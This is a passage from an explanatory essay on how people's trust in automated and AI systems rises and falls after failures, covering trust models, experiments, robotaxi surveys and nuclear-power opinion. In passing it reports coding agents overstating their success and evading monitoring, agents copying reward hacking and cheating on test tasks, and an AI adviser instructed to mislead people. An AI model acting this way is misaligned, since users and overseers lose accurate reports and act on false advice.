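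Participants also judged the aid against their own performance, a contrast effect. The aid gained 1.9 points for good advice when the participant had first been wrong, but 1.2 when the participant had already been right. This is easier to defend, since advice is more useful to people who would otherwise have made a mistake. The aid also seemed to lose more for bad advice when participants had first been right (5.0 points against 4.2), but that difference could be due to chance.

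The three-to-one ratio may be reasonable rather than an overreaction. Someone who gives a system a 75% chance of success expects three successes for every failure. If each success raised their trust by one point and each failure lowered it by one, their trust would keep rising even though the system performed exactly as expected. For trust to stay at 75%, a failure has to lower it three times as much as a success raises it. The three groups' final trust averaged about 71 out of 100. If that score is read as a probability, it would justify a ratio of about 2.4, not much less than the 2.6 and 3.1 in the experiment.

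The final trust ratings are better evidence of overreaction. They were 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid, which is 6 to 13 points below the aids' actual reliability. Even this evidence is uncertain, because the scale ran from no trust to complete trust, so a rating of 82 need not mean that someone expects the aid to be right 82% of the time.

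### Where trust settles in the long run

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model of how such changes add up. They represent trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. One can think of α as a weighted count of successes and β as a weighted count of failures. The model's prediction of trust is the average of the distribution:

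trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight w<sub>s</sub> to α, and each failure adds a weight w<sub>f</sub> to β. The starting values, α₀ and β₀, represent the person's attitude before seeing the system work.

Suppose the system's reliability is r. After n tasks, it has succeeded about rn times and failed about (1 − r)n times, so:

trust ≈ (α₀ + rn·w<sub>s</sub>) / (α₀ + β₀ + rn·w<sub>s</sub> + (1 − r)n·w<sub>f</sub>)

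As n grows, the starting values become negligible and n cancels out. If a failure counts k times as much as a success, so that k = w<sub>f</sub> / w<sub>s</sub>, this leaves:

long-run trust = r / (r + k(1 − r))

When k is 1, trust settles at the system's true reliability. When k is greater than 1, it settles below:

| Reliability | Long-run trust, k = 2 | Long-run trust, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54% | 32% |
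| 90% | 82% | 64% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The value of 5 is only illustrative. If the final ratings in the picture experiment were probabilities, they would imply a k of about 1.4 to 2.

The formula is a problem for the view that experience calibrates trust. If people see every failure and give failures too much weight, their trust settles too low, and more experience doesn't correct it. They may still tell systems apart very well. With k at 5, trust differs by 31 points between a 90% reliable system and a 99% reliable one, so resolution is high although calibration is poor. But people often don't see every failure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback found an adviser that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right.

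Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials, steering them and checking their images for threats. Failures generally had more weight than successes. The model's typical error in predicting a person's trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's earlier model. But Guo and Yang's model was a poor fit for some people whose trust swung much more than the drones' record would suggest, and for four who reported very low trust almost throughout.

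### Mistakes on easy tasks

A mistake on an easy task may damage trust more than one on a hard task, because it makes the system look incompetent. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 with an aid that helped people find targets in a display. *Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020) summarises the findings of that study and an earlier one. People whose aid had missed several obvious targets then trusted their own judgment over the aid's, even in complex cases where the aid was right. When the missed targets were harder to see, people did the opposite. Obvious false alarms had much the same effect as obvious misses.

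A single failure can make people distrust a machine and reject its help where they need it most, much as someone might refuse a model's help with mathematics because it miscounted mugs.

More recent experiments have found weaker effects. Chavaillaz and colleagues asked 120 psychology students to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of baggage, with help from an aid that drew a frame around suspicious objects. Some students saw false alarms about objects that resembled weapons, such as part of a suitcase's wheels, while others saw false alarms about objects that did not, such as a plastic box. The two groups trusted the aid about equally. The researchers suggest that people may already expect a machine to see differently from a human. The trust questionnaire may also have been insensitive, because it showed no difference between an aid that was right 72% of the time and one that was right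 91%.

The students also estimated how often the aid was right, which is a better test of the Beta model than a trust rating. Their average estimates were about 71% for the 91% aid and about 62% for the 72% aid. The implied values of k are about 4 and 1.6, so no single k fits both groups. These values may overstate how heavily students weighted failures, because nobody told them which alerts were correct during the main test. A student who overlooked a knife would have counted a correct alert as a false alarm.

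In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with generative AI. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. People who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and people who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, not a significant difference. Failures on simple diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI slightly more, so such failures may affect opinions more than use.

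The bids also suggest that people reacted too little to the number of failures:

| Failures in ten attempts | Value of a try, if the tool kept the same success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Between the first group and the last, the value of a try fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents. People bid far too little for the best version of the tool and about the right amount for the worst. The bids are an imperfect measure of trust, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability, and because many people dislike gambling even at good odds. Still, neither self-doubt nor a dislike of gambling obviously explains why the bids changed so little.

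### Early failures, late failures and recovery

In the Beta model, a failure lowers trust most when people have little other evidence. Suppose α starts at 8 and β at 2, so trust starts at 80%, and each success adds 1 to α while each failure adds 5 to β. A failure on the first task cuts trust to 53%. If the person sees 100 successes first, trust reaches 98%, and a failure then cuts it only to 94%. But two people who start with the same α and β and see the same numbers of successes and failures end up with the same trust, whatever the order.

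Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that when a mistake happens can affect trust. They asked 364 people to imagine being military operators or social media moderators and to work with an AI system that flagged dangerous or harmful images. Each person saw 14 images. The system either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when the mistake was severe and came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last.

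This effect was clear only in the military version. Participants also rated their trust right after the last image, so those who had just seen a mistake had no chance to regain confidence. Some who saw the mistake first said they came to trust the system because it got everything else right. Freel and colleagues also cite a study by Rossi and colleagues in which a robot's severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning than at the end, so the evidence on timing is mixed.

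A model based on memory could explain why recent failures matter more. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, treat trust as a by-product of ordinary remembering. People judge what a system will do by recalling similar experiences, and each memory has a strength of:

strength = log(Σ t<sup>−d</sup>) + random noise

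Here t is the time since each occurrence of the experience, and d sets how fast memories fade. If d is 0.5, an experience from 100 steps ago contributes a tenth as much to the sum as one from one step ago. A failure keeps its full weight forever in the Beta model, but in this one it loses influence over time, so trust can recover fully once a system stops failing.

Forgetting a failure helps if an engineer has fixed the fault, but trust can also recover when nothing has improved. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's trust in a robot that helped with bathing fell when the robot first made errors, then returned almost to its original level while the errors continued. Participants may have decided that the errors were harmless or just got used to them. The second explanation would support the view that operators come to trust autonomous systems too much.

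Other evidence suggests that the drop can be too large. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people's trust rose as they watched an AI system predict accurately, but trust dropped whenever they had trusted the system and it turned out to be less accurate than they were. After such a drop, their next prediction tended to be worse. The system was better than people on average, so they probably lost accuracy by relying on it less, although this analysis was exploratory.

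### Apologies and explanations

Researchers have also tested whether a machine can regain trust through what it tells people after a failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples of what a robot could say after taking a package to the wrong room. It could apologise and promise not to do it again, explain that a smudge on its camera caused the mistake and that someone has cleaned the lens, or deny responsibility and blame the room information it received.

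Messages meant to repair trust after a robot fails have had mixed results. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) explains that apologies are supposed to encourage forgiveness, while explanations are supposed to give people information. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot failed repeatedly and tried apologies, denials, promises or explanations, none of which brought trust back to its earlier level. The same review describes a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot if it tried to repair trust after its failure rather than during it.

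According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate, and a broken promise lowers trust more sharply than a simpler repair does. An apology that accepts blame can work better than a denial, which sometimes does worse than no response. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that included an explanation, although preferring an apology doesn't necessarily mean trusting the chatbot again. It also found that when a chatbot had shown bias, an explanation could sound like an excuse.

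An apology does not make a robot more reliable, so trust restored by an apology alone is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, even though most of this research treats restored trust as a success. It is therefore probably a good sign that people stop responding to apologies from a robot that keeps failing. An explanation, however, can be evidence that the robot has become more reliable if it identifies a cause that someone has fixed, such as the dirty camera.

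Explaining failures in advance may not help much either. Chavaillaz and colleagues told half of their students why the baggage aid might mistake a harmless object for a weapon. These students took longer than the others to confirm a weapon was present (1.59 seconds against 1.37), but they didn't find more weapons or estimate the aid's reliability more accurately. The explanation was short, and the researchers think more extensive, interactive training might work better.

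### When AI catches a person's mistake

People can also lose a lot of trust in a human after one mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning a course schedule with a human adviser. For some, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every schedule ended up correct.

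When the adviser worked alone, trust averaged 85 out of 100 without a mistake and 64 with one. When the adviser called in the AI, trust averaged 83 without a mistake and 67 with one. The drop seemed a little smaller with AI involved, but the difference could be due to chance. People who saw the AI catch a mistake did not trust it significantly more than people who saw it find nothing wrong.

The same team found a similar pattern with a simulated ultrasound scan. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 166 people imagined they were patients having a scan for a blood clot. Mistakes again lowered their opinion of the technician, while their trust in the AI hardly depended on whether it had corrected one.

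These results complicate the idea that people are uniquely harsh on machines, although the experiments didn't include a machine that made the same mistake. They also suggest that people may give little credit for a success, even one that prevents a failure. In the scheduling study, Kim and colleagues point out that their AI was always right, so participants had little basis for judging it. Still, AI checking could lower clients' trust in an expert even as it makes the expert's work more reliable, because it also reveals mistakes that clients would never have noticed.

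### Whether it is a mistake to give failures more weight

A high k makes trust a poor estimate of reliability, but it can still lead to good decisions when failures are costly. Suppose a failure costs five times as much as a success gains. Relying on the system is worthwhile only if:

r × 1 > (1 − r) × 5

Relying on the system is the right choice when its reliability is above five-sixths, or about 83%. With k at 5, long-run trust passes 50% at the same point. A person who relies on the system whenever their trust is above 50% will therefore always choose correctly, even though they would say that a 90% reliable system deserves only 64% trust.

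People can count the harm of failure twice, once when they estimate reliability and again when they decide how much reliability to require. If the same person also requires 83% trust before using the system because failures are harmful, they won't use it until it is more than 96% reliable. It is better to estimate reliability accurately and then set a higher standard for risky tasks.

Trust ratings often combine people's views of how often a system fails with their views of how much harm a failure could do. One participant in Freel and colleagues' study wrote that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This person evidently knew that the system had a good record and distrusted it because of what the mistake could have done, so their low rating doesn't necessarily mean they misjudged how often it fails.

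A failure can also be a sign that something has broken. Suppose a coding agent normally fails on one task in 1,000, but there is a 1% chance that its latest update has a fault that makes it fail half the time. Before using the new version, a user should expect it to succeed about 99.4% of the time. If it fails on the first task, there is an 83% chance that the update is faulty, and the user should expect it to succeed only 58% of the time. If it then succeeds on five tasks in a row, that figure should rise to 93%.

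A steep fall in trust after one failure can be reasonable, but only if trust also recovers quickly when the system works again. The possibility of a lasting fault doesn't justify the permanently low trust that a high k produces, because a long run of later successes is good evidence that there was none. Operators' trust in the simulated pasteurisation plant came fairly close to this ideal. But someone who stops using the agent after its first failure will never see the five successes.

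A high k also matters less as systems become more reliable, as the table of long-run trust shows. At Waymo's rate of 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, a passenger would be in a crash about once every 156,000 five-mile rides. Even if passengers gave a crash 1,000 times as much weight as a safe ride, their trust that a ride will be free of crashes would settle above 99%. So many people's distrust of robotaxis therefore can't be explained by overreaction to crashes they experience themselves, though their reactions to crashes in the news might explain it.

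## How publicised failures spread to systems that did not fail

Most people judge robotaxis without having ridden in one, relying on what they see in the street, hear from friends and read in the news. According to the TBD National Center, 81% of US adults in the Arizona State survey knew that companies offer rides in self-driving cars, but few had taken one.

### Learning from the news

A passenger experiences every ride they take, but a newspaper reader mostly hears about crashes because safe rides aren't news. News reports of crashes also seldom include the number of safe rides, which the reader would need to work out a failure rate.

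The Beta model from the previous section shows what happens to someone who treats news as if it were experience. If they give each reported failure a weight of 1 and never hear of a success, then after F reports:

trust = α₀ / (α₀ + β₀ + F)

This formula does not include the system's reliability. A reader who starts with α₀ = 8 and β₀ = 2 has 80% trust before any reports, 40% after ten and 7% after 100, whether the failures came from a thousand rides or a hundred million.

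A growing service can lose trust even as it gets safer. If a company drives ten times as many miles and halves its crash rate, readers could see five times as many crash reports. This might partly explain why comfort with robotaxis fell between 2019 and 2025.

A careful reader can correct for some of this. Reporters are keen to cover robotaxi crashes, so in a city with hundreds of robotaxis, a month without a crash story is some evidence that the cars are driving safely.

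Collections of AI failures also don't show how often the systems were used. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports in which users describe AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 3.4% as severe and 41% as doing no real damage. But nobody knows how many agent sessions produced these reports, so users can't work out from them how often to expect trouble.

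By contrast, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) started from 8,600 real coding sessions. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and around 2% a severe case of one evading monitoring. If those rates held elsewhere, a developer who ran 50 sessions a week would have about one of each every week.

Early reports can also get the cause of a failure wrong. In April 2021, two men died in a Tesla crash in Texas, and police initially said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. YouGov's impression score for Tesla, which measures how positively people feel about the brand, fell from 14.2 to 8.8 amid publicity about the company's Autopilot system. The NTSB later attributed the crash to a drunk driver going too fast.

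### Why bad news has more effect than good news

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. His evidence came from 103 students who imagined a nuclear power plant in their community and rated how much each of 45 news events would change their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, had much more effect than good news, such as a year without reported problems.

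The only good news that raised trust substantially was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists received the legal power to shut the plant down. This fits the view that public distrust is about control, since that power raised trust more than a clean record did.

Slovic offered several explanations. People notice accidents and lies because they are specific events, whereas safe operation doesn't happen at a particular moment. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Distrust also sustains itself, because people who distrust a plant avoid the contact that might change their minds. Similarly, Gao and Lee's simulated operators stopped using a machine and so never learned that it was working again.

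Some asymmetry is reasonable, however. Suppose a badly run plant has a serious problem one year in ten and a well-run plant one year in 100. A year with a problem is ten times as likely at the badly run plant, but a year without one is only 1.1 times as likely at the well-run plant. One bad year should therefore change people's opinion far more than one good year. Slovic's students may have been responding to how informative each event was, as well as to whether it was good or bad.

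Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found a similar asymmetry among 396 people in Britain who answered questions about genetically modified food. But *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, about the nuclear industry and the food supply, in which the effect of news depended on people's existing trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad.

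In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues argued that journalists, campaigners, officials and ordinary conversation can make the public reaction to an event much larger or smaller than the physical harm would suggest. They called this the social amplification of risk. In their account, the effects can then spread from the company involved to its industry and to other technologies.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is a standard example. It killed nobody at the time but led to stricter rules for nuclear plants across the US. Amplification is more likely when people dread a risk because it seems catastrophic, involuntary and out of their control. Robotaxis partly fit this description. Passengers have little control over the car and pedestrians never agreed to share the road with it, but a single crash rarely kills many people.

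### From one algorithm to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested whether people generalise more from a machine's failure than from a person's. Participants read a news story about wrong decisions on public benefits. Some read that an algorithm had made them, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make similar mistakes elsewhere, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely):

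| Story and participants | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security, 300 US adults | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Benefit fraud, 202 technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |

These ratings measure expected error rather than trust. The gap was about half a point each time, even among technology workers. But everyone in these three studies had read about a failure, so people might have rated algorithms worse even without reading about one.

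Two further studies make that less likely. In one, everyone learned that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong, and the gap remained. Participants also rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7), and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap. Scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no significant difference. In the other study, the gap disappeared when participants learned that the algorithms, or the people, doing the job varied widely. If a general dislike of algorithms had caused the gap, it should have remained.

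Similar effects appear among operators. In an experiment Keller and Rice reported in 2010, people flew a simulated aircraft with several automated aids and treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated an unreliable one. Keller and Rice called this system-wide trust, as opposed to trust in each component.

*Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later test by Walliser and colleagues. About 160 people supervised four simulated drones that identified targets in images, which the participants could check themselves. For some participants, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right. When participants had information about the drones' performance, they trusted the faulty one much less than the others. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more, than people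 did when all four were perfect.

This seems harder to defend than the reaction to benefit errors, because the participants had information about each drone. Their trust still had good resolution, since they checked the faulty drone most. Participants without performance information showed no significant differences in trust, so the information improved resolution even though it also made participants somewhat distrust the perfect drones.

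### Fear of self-driving cars since 2016

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, regularly asks US drivers whether they would trust a self-driving car or be afraid to ride in one. Its results make it possible to compare fear with publicised crashes. In the table, I have worked out the "unsure" share after 2018 by subtraction:

| Survey | Afraid | Would trust | Unsure |
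|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| 2019 | 71% | – | – |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| January 2023 | 68% | – | – |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% |

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. AAA phoned 1,014 adults in the first week of April, after that death and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The share who were afraid of self-driving cars had risen ten percentage points since late 2017, more than chance would easily explain.

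But the rise only brought fear back to about its earlier level. Three-quarters of drivers were afraid in both 2016 and early 2017, according to Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars*. That share then fell by more than ten percentage points during 2017, and no single event explains why. Fear also didn't fade quickly after the Uber crash, and 71% of drivers were still afraid in 2019, according to Insurance Journal.

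The 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023 has no obvious single cause either. AAA's Greg Brannon called it unexpected but pointed to crashes caused by over-reliance on existing vehicle technology, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. If that is right, failures of partial driving automation lowered trust in fully self-driving cars. Some drivers confuse the two, since 22% expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision.

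The share of people afraid of self-driving cars fell from 73% in 2018 to 55% in 2022, but people may not have grown more trusting. The share who would trust a self-driving car also fell, from 20% to 15%, while the unsure share rose from 7% to about 30%. Among people who gave a definite answer, 78% were afraid in 2018, 79% in 2022, 88% in 2024 and 82% in 2025. The 2018 survey was by phone, whereas most people answered the 2023 survey online, where it may be easier to choose "unsure".

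The latest fall, from 66% to 61%, could be due to chance. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports a 2025 sample of 888 adults and a margin of error of 4.4 points, which makes the margin for a change between two such surveys about six points.

### The Cruise crash and what the company left out

In October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

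Cruise told reporters about the collision but not the dragging, which it also left out of its first report to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, citing safety and withheld information. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty over its incomplete reports, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The crash was evidence about reliability because the car had failed to recognise that a person was underneath it. Cruise's incomplete disclosure was evidence about honesty, but it also bore on reliability because it gave people a reason to doubt the company's other safety reports. Neither was direct evidence that Waymo's cars were dangerous or that Waymo was hiding crashes.

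The case had little visible effect on AAA's figures. Nine months before the crash, 68% of drivers reported fear, compared with 66% in the 2024 survey. Many drivers may already have been too wary for one more crash to matter, or the effect may have been local or brief.

People can also think worse of a company while becoming more willing to use it. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impressions of Waymo declined in 2026 while the share considering its service grew faster. Both could happen if opinion became more divided. For example, if the number of people in a group of 100 who like Waymo rises from 20 to 30, while the number who dislike it rises from 10 to 30, the net impression falls from +10 to zero. The number who would consider using it could still rise from 15 to 25.

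People in cities where Waymo operates are more likely to accept driverless cars, according to Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*. This may be because they have more chances to see uneventful rides, or because Waymo chooses cities where people are already receptive.

### When it is reasonable to generalise

One system's failure can be good evidence about another if they share a cause of failure. Suppose someone thinks that each company's cars have a 2% chance of a serious software flaw, and a crash reveals one in company A's cars. If company B has a 30% chance of using the same software, the chance that its cars have a serious flaw rises to about 31%. If the chance of shared software is only 1%, the chance of a flaw in B's cars rises to about 3%.

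The Uber crash should have had only a small effect on trust in other companies' cars. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. By contrast, a flaw in an AI model can affect every product built on it. A system's own record also matters. Waymo's lower crash rate in the IIHS study should outweigh most of the doubt that another company's crash raises about Waymo's cars.

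AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. In networks of 256 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of other agents. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. If one agent in a team cheats, a user therefore has reason to check its teammates, even those with clean records.

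AI agents differ too much for one level of trust to be accurate for all of them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Someone who expected every agent to cheat in 32% of runs would be wrong by about 31 percentage points for each of these two.

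Knowing who made a model only sometimes helps predict how often it will cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, close to Astra's rate. But two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who rejected all of Google's models because of Flash would overestimate how often these two cheat. These rates come from test scenarios, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will cheat in someone's own work.

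### How long distrust of nuclear power lasted

Nuclear power offers a longer record of how publicised failures affect trust. After Three Mile Island, American opinion turned against building more plants, and opposition persisted through the 1980s. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 increased that opposition, although the Soviet reactor had a very different design from American commercial reactors. By 2010, Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy, but differences in how polls worded their questions make it hard to say exactly when opinion recovered.

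A year after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Gallup found 57% support for nuclear power in the US, only five points lower than in 2010. Support then fell to 44% in 2016, with no comparable accident to explain it, and was back to 61% by 2025. As with fear of self-driving cars, the largest change did not closely follow the most publicised failure.

The reaction to a failure can have lasting effects even if public opinion recovers. Germany shut eight reactors after Fukushima, although they faced no comparable tsunami risk, and closed its last three in April 2023. By then, most Germans polled opposed the closures.

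## Whether people see the failures that should lower their trust

Most failures never reach the news, and even the person relying on the system misses some of them. Someone can act on a chatbot's wrong answer and never learn that it was wrong. An unnoticed failure looks like a success, so the view that experience brings trust into line with reliability assumes that people find out about failures.

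### An adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this assumption in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size.

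Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again. The adviser was usually an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, correct or not.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to the adviser's side:

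| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser (123 adults) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

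When people got feedback, they followed an AI adviser with a good record far more often than one with a bad record, but without feedback the record made no clear difference. In the third experiment, people without feedback followed the adviser with the bad record more often (48% versus 38%), but that gap could easily be chance.

The figures were lower in the third experiment because the last question was always one the participant had answered correctly and very confidently. The adviser was therefore always wrong in that conversation, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer. Feedback protected people from an adviser that had been wrong all along, but it seems to have made them more likely to accept the first mistake of an adviser that had been right (67% switched, compared with 38% without feedback).

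Accepting that mistake may have been reasonable. Participants who received feedback had just learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, while the adviser had been right about all four. Still, this is close to the problem Bainbridge described, in which a good record makes people less likely to catch an eventual failure.

Trust in the AI adviser was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with it in the first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Four correct answers raised the AI's rate only slightly, to 90%, while getting half its answers wrong lowered it to 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in these systems rather than gain it. If so, feedback is useful mainly because it reveals failures, and people who don't get feedback keep most of their initial trust.

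### Noticing a mistake without learning from it

Participants without feedback noticed some of the bad advice. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, people who disagreed with the adviser accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they said the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes. Yet in the last conversation, they followed both advisers equally often.

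Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to reject a particular answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Experience with a system's mistakes can therefore fail to lower people's trust, either because they don't notice a mistake or because they notice it but don't count it against the system.

Even people who got feedback didn't fully act on it. In the first experiment, participants gave the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its advice in the last conversation. They were close to guessing on that question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance. Feedback also did little to help participants understand why the adviser was wrong. They thought it about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been told to mislead them, when in fact it had been told to mislead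 them.

Knowing the subject didn't seem to help people resist the adviser. Those who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more of the original questions right but were no better at resisting it. People who said they enjoy thinking hard resisted it slightly better.

These percentages may not hold in everyday use. Participants had only five conversations in a single session, and in the first experiment the conversations averaged little more than a minute. The questions were also hard. Students initially got about 49% right, no better than guessing, and they weren't paid for accuracy. A programmer who uses a coding agent for months will notice many mistakes without being told. But people often ask AI about things they don't know, and feedback on medical or career advice can take years or never come.

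### When a system gets worse

The advisers' accuracy in these experiments stayed constant while they built up a record, but a system can also deteriorate during use. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built software that tracks a person's trust in a chatbot and compares it with an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. A hidden observer sometimes made the chatbot's answers worse, usually in ways the participants had said would matter to them.

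In 16 of 25 such cases, the measure of the participant's trust didn't change, and this was true of both experts and non-experts. When people seemed to trust the chatbot too much, the software also warned them to check the output. The warning alone left the trust measure unchanged in 21 of 26 cases. Correcting a bad answer lowered trust in three of nine cases, perhaps because the correction revealed a flaw that the participant had missed.

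Ding and colleagues designed the study to test their software, and its 15 participants are too few to show how users behave in general. About 85% of the trust measure came from whether participants accepted each answer, so someone who spotted a minor flaw and sensibly accepted the rest of the answer could look as if they had noticed nothing.

### Adding unnoticed failures to the Beta model

The Beta model of trust described earlier assumes that people see every failure. The extension below is only an illustration, and Guo and Yang did not propose or test it. Suppose a person notices a share d of a system's failures (the detection rate) and counts the rest as successes. With r as the system's reliability, they notice a failure on this share of tasks:

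noticed failures = d(1 − r)

Everything else looks like a success. If a noticed failure counts k times as much as a success, trust eventually settles at:

long-run trust = (1 − d(1 − r)) / (1 − d(1 − r) + k·d(1 − r))

For a system that is 90% reliable and a person whose k is 5:

| Share of failures noticed | Noticed failures per 100 tasks | Long-run trust |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 64% |
| 50% | 5 | 79% |
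| 20% | 2 | 91% |
| 10% | 1 | 95% |

A person who notices every failure trusts this system far too little, while one who notices a tenth of them trusts it too much. When failures are rare, a person overtrusts a system if k × d is less than about 1, where d is the share of failures they notice. A person whose k is 5 therefore overtrusts a very reliable system if they notice fewer than about one failure in five. For a person whose k is 2, the threshold is about half.

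At a detection rate of about 22%, the two errors cancel and this person's trust matches the system's 90% reliability. The match is a coincidence, because if reliability fell to 50% and the person still noticed 22% of the failures, their trust would fall only to about 62%.

Trust in this model depends on how often a person notices a failure, whether failures are rare or hard to see. If a system fails on 10% of tasks and its user notices one failure in ten, trust ends up at 95%, the same as for a system that fails on 1% of tasks and whose user notices every failure. The user can't tell whether a system has stopped making mistakes or has started making mistakes that are harder to see.

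The same person can also trust an agent too much on one task and too little on another. Suppose a coding agent succeeds 90% of the time at both building web pages and writing secure code. The developer notices every broken page but only a tenth of the security flaws. With k at 5, their trust settles at 64% for web pages and 95% for security. It would be better to check the security work more closely, but the developer's experience encourages them to check it less.

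Professional testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands. If developers noticed failures in general at that rate, they would come to overtrust the agent unless k was above about 7. But a developer who approves a bad command may well discover the damage later, so developers could notice a much larger share of failures than they catch in advance.

### How many successes are enough

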